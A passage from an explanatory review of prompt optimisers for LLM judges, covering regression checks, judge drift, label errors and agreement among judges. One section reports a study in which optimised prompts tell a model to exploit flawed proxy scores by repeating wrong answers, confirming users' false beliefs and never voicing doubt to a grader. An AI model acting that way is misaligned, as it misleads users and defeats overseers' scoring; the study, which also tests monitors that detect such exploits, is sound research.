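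The paper also shows what a prompt for answering yes/no questions looked like after 12 steps of this kind. One rule defines a "project", with categories such as TV shows, films, specials and spin-offs, and was presumably written for a single question. Other rules require the model to compare several reliable sources and check its conclusion against a known correct answer, which a model answering from memory can't do.

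The optimiser STEVE, which is built on TextGrad, tries to prevent the decline with a check for regressions, meaning cases that the old prompt got right and the new one gets wrong. At each step it takes four cases that the current prompt fails and writes three new prompts. It also draws 20 cases at random from a pool that the seed prompt answered correctly. Each new prompt then gets the score

improvement − λ × max(0, regression), with λ = 1.5 + 0.1t,

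where improvement is the rise in accuracy on the four failed cases, regression is the fall in accuracy on the 20 others, and t is the number of steps so far. The best new prompt replaces the current one if its score is above zero.

Correcting one of the four failures adds 0.25 to the new prompt's score. At the first step, breaking one of the 20 cases in the pool subtracts 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, so one correction can outweigh three regressions. By the twelfth step, each regression subtracts 0.13, so one correction can outweigh only one. The pool never changes, so this check doesn't protect cases that the prompt learned to handle after the start. It would protect more cases if optimisation started from a careful hand-written judge prompt, which already gets most of the labelled cases right.

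The paper tested versions of STEVE with parts removed. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the questions and GPT-4o wrote the prompts.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt ("think step by step") | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Feedback on correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Feedback on all answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Feedback on errors, no regression check | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
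| Feedback on errors, with regression check | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

The regression check added between 1.7 and 3.5 points. Without it, the optimised prompts still scored higher than the seed prompt on all three tasks, so the drop to 73.2% was not typical. One reason may be that the main experiments kept the prompt with the best validation score instead of the last one.

Even the benefit of the check is uncertain, because each of these test sets had only 100 questions. On object counting, final accuracy was 92.0% with 5 protected cases, 95.7% with 20, and 91.0% with 40. There is no obvious reason for a more thorough check to produce a worse prompt, so differences of three or four points may be noise.

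Across ten reasoning tasks and three prompt-writing models, ordinary TextGrad scored 1.8 to 7.2 points below the seed prompt in five of 30 settings, while STEVE never scored below it. In a repeat with GPT-5.4 Mini answering and GPT-5.4 writing the prompts, TextGrad beat the seed on all four tasks, including one on writing code. STEVE beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two hard puzzle tasks and by at most half a point on the other two.

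### Harder versions of the same task

A prompt can also improve on the task it was tuned for but fail on a slightly different one. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven. In one kind of puzzle, the model works out the order of the objects from clues. In the other, it tracks the objects through a series of swaps. The seed prompt asked the model to think step by step and specified the answer format. None of the paper's main tasks involved judging.

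The table shows the prompts' accuracy on the seven-object puzzles during 12 steps of optimisation. Accuracy is averaged across both kinds of puzzle and two test models.

| Step | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad, prompt length (tokens) | 41 | 246 | 264 | 289 | 351 |
| TextGrad, accuracy (%) | 42.0 | 43.0 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 39.8 |
| TextReg, prompt length (tokens) | 41 | 135 | 139 | 152 | 160 |
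| TextReg, accuracy (%) | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 48.1 | 47.0 |

TextGrad's prompt grew more than eightfold and ended about two points less accurate than the seed prompt. On new three-object puzzles, however, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.2% on ordering and from 84.5% to 89.8% on swaps, so a developer who tested only on three-object puzzles would not have seen the loss.

However, the model changed along with the puzzles. Fu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to answer the questions during optimisation and other small models for the final tests. In the main experiment, TextGrad's prompts scored 38.0% with Llama 3 8B on seven-object swaps, compared with 36.5% for an unoptimised step-by-step prompt. When Llama 3 8B was also used during optimisation, TextGrad reached 47.6%. In this case, the change of model probably lowered accuracy more than the harder puzzles did.

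### A penalty on narrow rules

Fu and colleagues' own optimiser, TextReg, tries to keep a prompt short and its rules general. For counting objects, a broad rule would be to list each item before giving the total. A narrow one would be to count tomatoes as vegetables. They define a prompt's inefficiency as

I(p) = length in tokens × (1 − average scope),

where a rule's scope runs from 0 to 1 and measures how relevant it is across the whole range of inputs. A 350-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4 has an inefficiency of 210, while a 160-token prompt with an average scope of 0.7 has one of 48.

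TextReg never calculates this number, because nobody can measure scope directly. Before each rewrite, a model sorts the criticisms into general rules, patches for particular cases, and matters of style, and discards the last two groups. TextReg also keeps a list of accepted rules and how often each has come up, since a correction that recurs is more likely to be general. After the rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, TextReg adds a request to shorten or generalise the prompt to the next rewrite's instructions.

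TextReg calls the prompt-writing model about twice as often as TextGrad, and the extra calls alone could explain its advantage. Fu and colleagues therefore also ran a version of TextGrad that generates eight rewrites per step and has a model choose the best. This version used slightly more calls than TextReg. The results below are averages over four test models.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordering, 5 objects | Ordering, 7 objects | Swaps, 5 objects | Swaps, 7 objects | Average |
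|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised step-by-step prompt | 55.2 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| TextGrad | 49.8 | 46.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 53.2 |
| TextGrad with a length penalty | 54.8 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| TextGrad with eight rewrites per step | 54.9 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| TextReg | 56.9 | 51.5 | 68.4 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

On average, ordinary TextGrad was no more accurate than the unoptimised prompt. It lost about as much accuracy on ordering as it gained on swaps. TextReg beat ordinary TextGrad by 7.0 points, but the extra rewrites alone accounted for 4.7 of those points, so controlling narrow rules explains at most about a third of the gain.

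TextReg scored about two points lower on average than TextGrad on the original three-object puzzles. When Fu and colleagues removed the check for longer and narrower prompts, average accuracy on those puzzles rose from 88.8% to 90.1%, but accuracy on the harder ones fell. Removing the filter on criticisms lowered accuracy on both sets. The check therefore slightly reduces accuracy on familiar cases but improves it on unfamiliar ones, and a developer whose test set resembles the training data would see only the drop.

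The TextReg experiments also used two fuller starting prompts, of 55 and 57 words, one of them labelled "hand-written". TextReg had the highest accuracy in seven of eight comparisons with TextGrad and a third optimiser. The starting prompts contained only general advice on reasoning, so the result provides little evidence about prompts that experts have revised in response to a model's errors.

### Prompt length

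Length alone probably doesn't explain why long prompts often do badly on new data. In the TextReg experiment, the third optimiser's final prompts were shorter than TextReg's (131 tokens against 160) but about three points less accurate on the seven-object puzzles. *ESPO* tested length more directly by limiting GEPA's prompts to 1.2 times the length of the seed. This cut the average prompt from 1,878 characters to 1,171 without improving accuracy, probably because the limit removed useful rules along with redundant ones.

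A prompt's content matters more than its length. In a financial text task, the optimiser in *SAGE* (2026) kept adding rules for telling similar labels apart. Its prompt reached about 12,000 tokens and did poorly on the test set, while the prompts from two simpler optimisers levelled off near 3,000. On a different task, where SAGE's optimiser could trace the failures to a specific fault, it wrote the shortest prompts of the three, at about 1,500 tokens.

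Adding rules may also just replace one kind of error with another. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a program that writes exam questions and lists of acceptable answers. Rules that demanded more precise answers cut the number of lists with wrong answers from eight to three, but the number with missing answers rose from two to four. These counts are tiny, but the GEPA prompt for checking citations had a similar effect. It accepted more genuine references but missed more invented ones.

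### General advice that makes things worse

General instructions added by hand can also make a prompt worse. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added such instructions to very simple prompts and tested them with two small models. The tasks were extracting data in a strict format and answering questions from supplied sources with citations, and neither involved judging.

| Cases passed, out of 30 | Simple prompt | Generic rules added | Full set of improvements | Advice written to avoid conflicts |
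|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction, Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Answers from sources, Llama 3 8B | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Answers from sources, Qwen 2.5 7B | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |

With the same generic rules, Qwen's score rose from 4 cases to 22 on extraction but fell from 26 to 9 on answering from sources. Chance can't easily explain the fall, since the 95% confidence intervals (70–95% before and 17–48% after) don't overlap. Llama's changes on answering from sources are small enough to be chance. Even the advice that Commey wrote specifically to avoid conflicting with that task lowered both models' scores on it.

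The checks tested for citation marks and expected words, so some answers that failed may have been correct but in the wrong form. Commey recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after every prompt change, which is equally sensible for edits by people and by optimisers.

### Judge drift

Kleinkop and colleagues ran the most direct test of these problems on LLM judges. They use "judge drift" to mean that an unchanged judge agrees less with people when the cases it evaluates change. If the shop started selling furniture, its judge might get questions about assembly that its prompt doesn't cover.

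The data came from FairBotBench, a set of German and English conversations with shopping chatbots that people rated for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation. Each run was a stream of 500 conversation turns. The program updated the judge prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only human scores it had already received. After turn 214, the mix of high and low human scores changed abruptly.

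They used five optimisers, alone and in combination:

- GEPA.
- SIMBA, which adds a rule or worked examples at each step.
- Rubric Synthesis, in which a stronger model writes 12 new scoring rubrics and the program keeps the best of these and the current one.
- Two methods of searching for good sets of worked examples, one of which uses a Bayesian search similar to MIPROv2's.

The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. The table shows the percentage reduction in the judge's MAE compared with a static prompt, for eight of the twelve combinations of judge and optimiser. Each figure is the median of three runs on one type of stream, called Low-First.

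| Judge and optimiser | Before the change (items 164–214) | Just after (215–265) | After the next update (266–417) | End (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 58.0 | −12.1 | 10.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT, GEPA | 52.8 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| GPT, GEPA then examples | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT, SIMBA then Rubric Synthesis | 57.9 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 34.0 |
| Gemma, Rubric Synthesis (large) | 59.2 | −11.0 | 16.0 | 38.6 |
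| Gemma, examples | 39.7 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma, SIMBA (small) | 56.8 | 43.0 | 36.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium) | 58.7 | 31.3 | 45.8 | 51.0 |

With the GPT judge, the medium version of Rubric Synthesis went from 58.0% better than the static prompt to 12.1% worse when the conversations changed, and finished 24.9% better. It lost its lead partly because its MAE rose from 0.37 to 0.66, and partly because the static prompt happened to suit the new conversations better. The published percentages imply that the static prompt's MAE fell from a little over 0.8 to about 0.6.

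Several of the optimised Gemma judges stayed well ahead of the static prompt throughout. The static prompt's MAE with Gemma was about 0.9 both before and after the change, so it was a weaker baseline. The prompts with searched examples were particularly steady, with an MAE between 0.53 and 0.57 in every period.

The results depended heavily on the type of change. In another type of stream, Split, the medium Rubric Synthesis prompt for GPT went from 55.2% better than the static prompt to 77.7% worse. Over the 152 items after the next update, it was 106.4% worse, with an MAE of 1.33 on a five-point scale. After the last update, it was 35.8% better again. In the third type, Easy, there was no such drop, and the GPT judges' lead over the static prompt grew after the change.

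The choice of validation data may explain the failed update. By default, the program used the newest cases for training and the previous batch for validation. At item 265, half the training cases came from after the change, but all the validation cases came from before it. A rubric written for the new conversations would therefore have been chosen only if it also scored well on the old ones. The judge recovered after the update at item 417, which was the first to include validation cases from after the change.

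A change in how often people give each score can reverse a gain even if the judge treats good and bad replies as before. The shop's rule that replies are almost always acceptable raised accuracy slightly when people accepted 80% of replies. Suppose the chatbot gets worse and people accept only half. The judge with that rule accepts every good reply but rejects only a quarter of the bad ones, so its accuracy is 62.5%. The original judge accepts 92.5% of the good replies and rejects half of the bad ones, so its accuracy is about 71%.

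Kleinkop and colleagues say the drop after the change is consistent with prompts becoming too specialised, but that they have not shown that overfitting caused it. They used one data set and three runs per condition, and the judge received accurate human scores immediately, which is rare in practice.

The static prompt was also a weak baseline. The G-Eval software had generated it, and no expert had revised it. The version in the paper tells the judge to score each input "relative to the others", although the judge sees only one response at a time. A careful hand-written rubric might have started with a much lower error, and the experiment doesn't show how accurate it would have remained after the change.

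In one test, the program updated the prompt sooner by running Rubric Synthesis whenever the average error over the last 20 scored items reached 0.4, instead of following the fixed schedule. This lowered the GPT judge's overall MAE on the Low-First streams from 0.53 to 0.47. It also meant more updates, each of which cost money and could make the prompt worse.

### Moving a prompt to another model

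Developers often replace the model behind a judge because a better or cheaper one comes out or the provider withdraws the old one. An optimised prompt may then contain instructions that corrected the old model's tendencies but are useless or harmful with the new one.

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 with a simplified version of GEPA and tried them on three other models. They compared the results with those from a detailed hand-written prompt based on current prompting advice. The tasks were writing algebra proofs that a computer can check and answering difficult science questions, not judging. The published scores are all multiples of 1/36, so each test probably had 36 questions.

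| Correct answers out of 36 | Algebra, hand-written | Algebra, GEPA | Science, hand-written | Science, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 | 36 | 33 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 22 | 33 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | 35 | 34 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 18 | 30 | 29 |

Pandey and colleagues' tests on other models are too small to show whether GEPA's prompts transfer well or poorly. They conclude that GEPA's improvements are specific to the model it used. The hand-written prompt did beat GEPA's in three of the six comparisons, but only by a single question each time. Both of GEPA's wins on DeepSeek were also by one question. The largest difference in the table is GEPA's five-question lead on algebra with GPT-5.4-mini, a model that was not used during optimisation.

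Larger experiments have also had mixed results, all on tasks other than judging:

- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts for solving chess puzzles raised another model's accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.
- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one text follows from another. The average effect was a loss of 1.4 percentage points.
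- *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) found that prompts developed on Qwen3-8B kept a useful part of their gains on Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b in most cases.

*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports how prompts for questions about images performed when they were developed on one model and used on another. Prompts that its optimiser developed on three other models gave the target model an average accuracy of 71.5% to 73.1%, about two to three and a half points lower than the 75.0% for a prompt developed on the target itself. All three still beat the 70.3% that TextGrad reached by working directly on the target, which suggests that a good optimiser can produce a better prompt than a weaker one even when it works on a different model from the target.

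None of these studies tested an optimised judge prompt on a different judge model. The closest evidence comes from hand-written prompts for checking citations, where the same short version helped GPT-5.1 but hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer who changes the judge model therefore needs to retest both the seed prompt and the optimised one on labelled cases, since their ranking may have changed.

### Feedback from a strict or a lenient judge

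An optimised prompt can also fit the particular judge that supplied the feedback. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with Swiss law exam questions in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They used a judge's feedback to optimise the prompt of the model that answers the questions, and did not change the judge's own prompt, which legal experts had refined. The study therefore doesn't address how to write a judge prompt.

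They ran ProTeGi with feedback from either Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, or DeepSeek-V3, a stricter one. They started from the exam benchmark's human-written prompt, which was modelled on how law students approach an exam. The table shows the gain over that prompt on 2,541 test questions, in points out of 100.

| Answering model | Strict judge's score, tuned with the strict judge | Strict judge's score, tuned with the lenient judge | Lenient judge's score, tuned with the lenient judge | Lenient judge's score, tuned with the strict judge |
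|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.4 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.0 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

Prompts tuned with the lenient judge transferred better than those tuned with the strict judge for all four models. For three of the models, even the strict judge rated the prompts tuned with the lenient judge higher.

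The wording of the prompts suggests that the strict judge's feedback made them too specific to transfer well. This judge often penalised answers for irrelevant content, and the optimiser turned its criticisms into narrow prohibitions. One prompt named a specific article of the Swiss criminal code and warned against discussing two others. The lenient judge more often pointed out what was missing, which led to general methods, such as identifying the type of question before choosing a structure, with permission to leave out sections that don't apply.

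Elganayni and colleagues ran each optimisation with a single random seed, and the two judges differ in more than strictness, so another pair of judges might not show the same pattern. The gains are also measured by the judges' scores. The researchers read only ten of the improved answers, those whose scores had risen most. They found them more detailed and legally plausible, but all ten were also longer than the originals.

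Human reviewers can be strict or lenient too. If a strict reviewer's comments mostly list things an answer should not contain, an optimiser might turn them into similar prohibitions in a judge prompt, but the study did not test this.

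## What happens when the optimiser's target differs from human judgement?

A prompt optimiser raises a score that only approximates what people want from the judge. The score can be agreement with recorded human labels, agreement among several LLM judges, or a proxy score, which usually correlates with quality but doesn't measure it directly. Any of these can rise without the judge improving.

Take the shop again. It wants its judge to reject polite replies that leave the question unanswered, like the one about the used kettle.

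| Target | How the score could rise without a better judge |
|---|---|
| Recorded labels | A hurried reviewer accepted several polite non-answers, and a new rule makes the judge accept them too |
| Agreement among judges | Five judges split three to two over such replies, and a new rule makes all five accept them |
| Proxy score | Customers give friendly replies high ratings, and a new rule makes the judge reward friendliness |

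### Errors in the labels

Random errors in the labels do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose a judge gives the right yes/no verdict on a fraction a of cases, and a fraction ε of the labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is then

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + a(1 − 2ε).

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 80% of the time appears right 74% of the time, and one that is right 85% of the time appears right 78%. The gain shrinks from five points to four, but the better prompt still scores higher on average, and a larger validation set makes that prompt easier to find.

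More labelled cases don't help when the labelling errors follow a pattern. If a reviewer wrongly accepted eight of 100 replies because they were polite, a rule to accept polite replies could raise the judge's agreement with the labels by eight points while making it wrong about eight more replies. A test set labelled by the same reviewer would show the same false gain.

Labels that come from everyday work often have errors of this kind. Shahidi and colleagues labelled 512 code changes by an AI agent according to whether engineers had merged or abandoned them. But engineers also abandon sound changes, for example because they duplicate other work. The "teacher" model, which discards a label it can't explain, discarded 60% of the labels on changes abandoned after code review, compared with 5.5% on merged changes. Reviewers' comments suggest that many of these decisions were right. Where the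 comments gave a reason for abandonment, it was a problem visible in the code for 13 of the 19 changes whose labels the teacher kept, but for only 14 of the 38 whose labels it discarded.

Shahidi and colleagues designed this filter to protect good changes from rejection, so it mostly catches errors that would make the judge too strict and tends to leave in errors that make the judge too lenient. When they deliberately changed some "abandoned" labels to "merged", the teacher kept 19 of the 22 false labels.

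### Criteria that change during grading

People can also change their minds about what counts as a good output while they are labelling. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift". It differs from judge drift, in which the cases change rather than people's standard.

Researchers watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. EvalGen suggests criteria, and GPT-4 writes several versions of a check for each one, either as code or as a judge prompt. The user grades some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the versions that best match those grades. The outputs in this study were lists of well-known people, companies and other entities that a model had extracted from tweets.

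Five of the nine developers added or reinterpreted criteria as they graded. Two of them at first rejected any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they required only that most entries be proper nouns. One developer twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

An optimiser that uses such labels has to fit two standards at once. Two nearly identical lists could have opposite labels because one was graded early and the other late, and no sensible rule would match both. If the developer divides the cases at random, the training, validation and test sets contain the same mixture of standards, so the test score won't reveal the problem. The developer would have to regrade the early cases.

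Two people can also mean different things by the same criterion. For example, two developers wanted no hashtags in the lists, but one wanted the model to leave out Nike entirely if the tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike", while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the "#" character. This matched the second developer's grades but not the first's. More grading wouldn't have helped, because every version of the check was based on the same misunderstanding of what the first developer meant.

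Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would stop changing with more time, because people adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw. But the sessions were short, and the study didn't test whether labels from early in a session lead to a worse judge.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, came closer to such a test. They asked 63 researchers to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea. They fitted an LLM evaluator to these ratings by regression, without rewriting its prompt. In a second round, typically about three weeks later, the researchers rated six ideas chosen by the evaluator and rated the human-written idea again.

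The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the rating of the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After subtracting each person's change on that idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The paper concludes that fitting the evaluator to the first ratings brought only a temporary benefit.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The 0.44-point rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the interval for the corrected result still includes a gain of 0.29. The weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly either. The study shows more clearly that people's ratings are inconsistent. When people rated the same idea twice, the reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating both times.

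### Agreement among judges

When several LLM judges disagree about a case, the rubric may be unclear, so a developer could look for the clauses that cause disagreement and rewrite them without collecting human labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this approach in October 2026 with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

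Their procedure makes one round of edits:

1. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, already has separate criteria.
2. The judges apply every clause to a development set. Five judges form ten pairs, and the program counts how often the pairs disagree about each clause.
3. The program selects the most disputed clauses, up to half of those for each quality and never more than five.
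4. The editor rewrites each selected clause after reading the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the program adds examples that all five judges passed or failed.

The starting rubrics were the benchmarks' own hand-written guidelines. As a control, the editor also rewrote an equal number of clauses randomly chosen from those not selected. This control was needed because any improvement might have come simply from adding detail or examples.

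Han and Kim tested the edited rubrics on SummEval, HealthBench and USR Topical-Chat, a set of conversational replies based on given facts. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but works with more than two raters. They decided in advance to count a rise in α as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero. They measured agreement with people by rank correlation on SummEval and USR, and by F1 averaged over the two verdicts on HealthBench.

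| Change (95% confidence interval) | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among judges, compared with the original rubric | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
| Agreement among judges, compared with random edits | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |
| Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

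On SummEval, editing the disputed clauses changed how much the judges agreed with one another, while random edits left this almost unchanged. But the judges' agreement with the expert raters showed no detectable change.

Neither of the other two data sets showed a significant change after correction for the nine planned tests. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians fell slightly (p = 0.155), but the edits covered only 5 of 34 criteria and 15% of the cases, so they could not have changed the overall score much. On USR, agreement among judges rose (p = 0.070).

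On all three data sets, the targeted edits also led to slightly lower agreement with people than the random edits. The differences were between 0.007 and 0.022, and every interval included zero, so this is only a hint that the targeted edits did harm.

The shop example shows how judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Suppose people reject the kettle reply, but only two of the five judges do. Four of the ten pairs of judges then agree. If the editor now defines an acceptable reply as polite and accurate, all five judges accept it and all ten pairs agree, but none of the judges matches the human label. If the editor had instead written that the reply must answer the question, all five judges would have rejected it, as people do, and the agreement score would have been the same.

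*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a study of 42 judges and eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58–66% as much as people agreed with each other. Most of the gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

Han and Kim used human labels only to measure the results, not to choose or edit clauses, so their experiment isn't evidence against optimisers such as GEPA and TextGrad when they use human labels. It does suggest that a few labels would be most useful for unclear clauses. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find these clauses, then a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean. They didn't test that combination.

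### Prompt duels without labels

A single LLM judge can also supply the whole signal. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, had two prompts answer the same questions while a judge chose the better answers. The optimiser treats the choice of duels as a bandit problem, like ProTeGi's choice of prompts to test. For each pair of prompts i and j, it draws a plausible win rate from

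Beta(Wᵢⱼ + 1, Wⱼᵢ + 1),

where Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i has beaten j. The distribution is wide when two prompts have met only a few times, so the draws vary and the program keeps testing that pair. The program picks a prompt that wins most of its pairings in these draws, then uses new draws to choose an opponent it hasn't clearly beaten. At intervals, a model writes variations of the current leader. The final choice is the prompt that beats the most others.

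The tasks were reasoning and question answering, not judging. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts and judged the duels. On 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, the winning prompts had the highest accuracy among methods that used no labels. The two hand-written baselines were generic instructions, one to think step by step and the other to plan before solving.

Results depended on how well the judge could recognise a correct answer. On a geometry task, when two prompts gave different answers, Llama picked the correct one 59% of the time. Accuracy on this task was 11.4 points higher when Wu and colleagues used labels to choose the final prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the correct answer 87% of the time, and using it as the judge instead of Llama led to better prompts.

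If the judge's mistakes are random, more duels can make up for them. Suppose two prompts give different answers to 20 questions, and the better prompt is right on 15 and the other on five. A judge that is right 87% of the time picks the better prompt on 68.5% of these questions, while one that is right 59% of the time picks it on only 54.5%. The weaker judge would need nearly 20 times as many questions to identify the better prompt with the same confidence. If the judge instead prefers longer answers whether or not they are right, more duels will only make the wrong choice more certain.

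On the question-answering tasks, the same Llama model also gave the final scores, so the prompts could have won by exploiting its biases. Wu and colleagues therefore had four other models score a sample of the answers from one task. The lead over a rival label-free optimiser was 0.18 points on a five-point scale with Llama and between 0.09 and 0.20 with the others. Ten people also compared 20 pairs of answers, and on average 87% of the people preferred the answer Llama had scored higher. These checks make it unlikely that the lead came only from Llama's biases, though models can share biases and 20 pairs is a small sample.

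Using duels to optimise a judge prompt would be riskier. An LLM judge would decide which of two verdicts on the kettle reply was better, and the winning prompt would tend to reflect that judge's standard, including its mistakes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method optimises "the judge's notion of quality rather than the true task metric".

### Exploiting a proxy score

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (November 2026), Biddulph and Carroll studied the instructions GEPA writes when the score has a known flaw. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the intended task. The instructions were for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model doing the task, not for a judge.

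Three tasks were designed so that a dishonest or mistaken answer could earn a high proxy score, and a separate "true" score measured quality. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table describes the highest-scoring prompt for each task. The first task had six versions with different kinds of hint, and the table includes only one of them.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy score | Instruction in the optimised prompt | Proxy score | True score |
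|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | On half the questions, it rewards repeating a wrong answer from earlier in the conversation | Repeat the earlier answer even if it is wrong | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Questions from people with false beliefs | It rewards agreeing with users who trust AI | Identify trusting users and confirm their beliefs | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Linking two words through common phrases, then criticising the links | An LLM grader reads the self-criticism and may mark down links it casts doubt on | Call every link valid and never express doubt | 0.63 | 0.24 |

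The word task's grader is the closest to an ordinary LLM judge. It was supposed to check the links, but the model could raise its score by praising its own work.

These examples don't show how often GEPA would exploit a flaw without instructions to do so. In most runs, including all three in the table, Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked the model that wrote the prompts to find ways to exploit flaws, because it seemed to avoid doing so otherwise. Two of those three runs also included answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning to get high scores.

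The study's main finding is that the exploits were easy to read. Among models that often exploited the flaw, a monitoring model found the strategy more often in GEPA's prompts than in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Another model was told what the exploit was and deleted the relevant instructions, which lowered the proxy score and raised the true score. The paper does not compare GEPA's prompts with careful hand-written ones.

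A developer can inspect an optimised judge prompt in the same way. The shop's rule that replies are almost always acceptable, an example of prevalence hacking, would be obvious to anyone who read the prompt. A rule to reward a courteous tone would be harder to catch, because it looks like a sensible criterion. Biddulph and Carroll also found rare prompts that caused the exploit without describing it. A prompt may also leave out a fault that the model already has, since the fault occurs without an instruction.

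### Faults in the hand-written standard

Hand-written prompts can also be wrong. Han and Kim got an F1 score 0.062 lower (95% interval 0.035 to 0.088) with HealthBench's official grading prompt than with their own format, which asked only for a score. The comparison was exploratory, but the difference was larger than any effect their edits had on agreement with people.

One HealthBench criterion shows how such a fault can arise. A response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, two judges passed a response made up entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the response failed the first step but still marked the criterion as met, apparently because it confused meeting the criterion with showing the behaviour the criterion forbids. A person reading the criterion could easily miss this problem, but comparing the verdicts with labels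 would reveal it.

An optimiser makes that comparison many times, so it can reveal faults even if nobody uses the final prompt. Shahidi and colleagues treat frequent refusals by their teacher model as a sign that the judge needs more information rather than a better prompt. They also advise asking reviewers to record why they abandon a change. Other tools look for faults in the criteria directly. The tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds scoring rules by comparing outputs with the same score and outputs with different scores. *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and examines the instructions it receives.

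Clearer criteria help only if the judge follows them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the conversations and responses the same, so the verdicts should have reversed too. Gemma's verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA's in 32.2%. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so poor rewriting may explain some of the failures. But if a judge gives the same verdict even when a criterion's meaning is reversed, neither a person nor an optimiser can correct it by rewording that criterion.

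## How can an optimised prompt be compared fairly with a hand-written one?

None of the judge studies described so far gave an expert and an optimiser the same labelled cases and then compared their prompts on new ones. If the shop wanted to do this for its support-chat judge, it could follow these steps:

1. Give the person and the optimiser the same instructions and labelled replies, and set a budget for each in advance.
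2. Divide the replies so that all those about one product or customer go into the same set.
3. Use the same judge model and output format throughout.
4. Run the optimiser several times, and have more than one person write a prompt.
5. Score the finished prompts on the test set once.

### Equal labels and a stated budget

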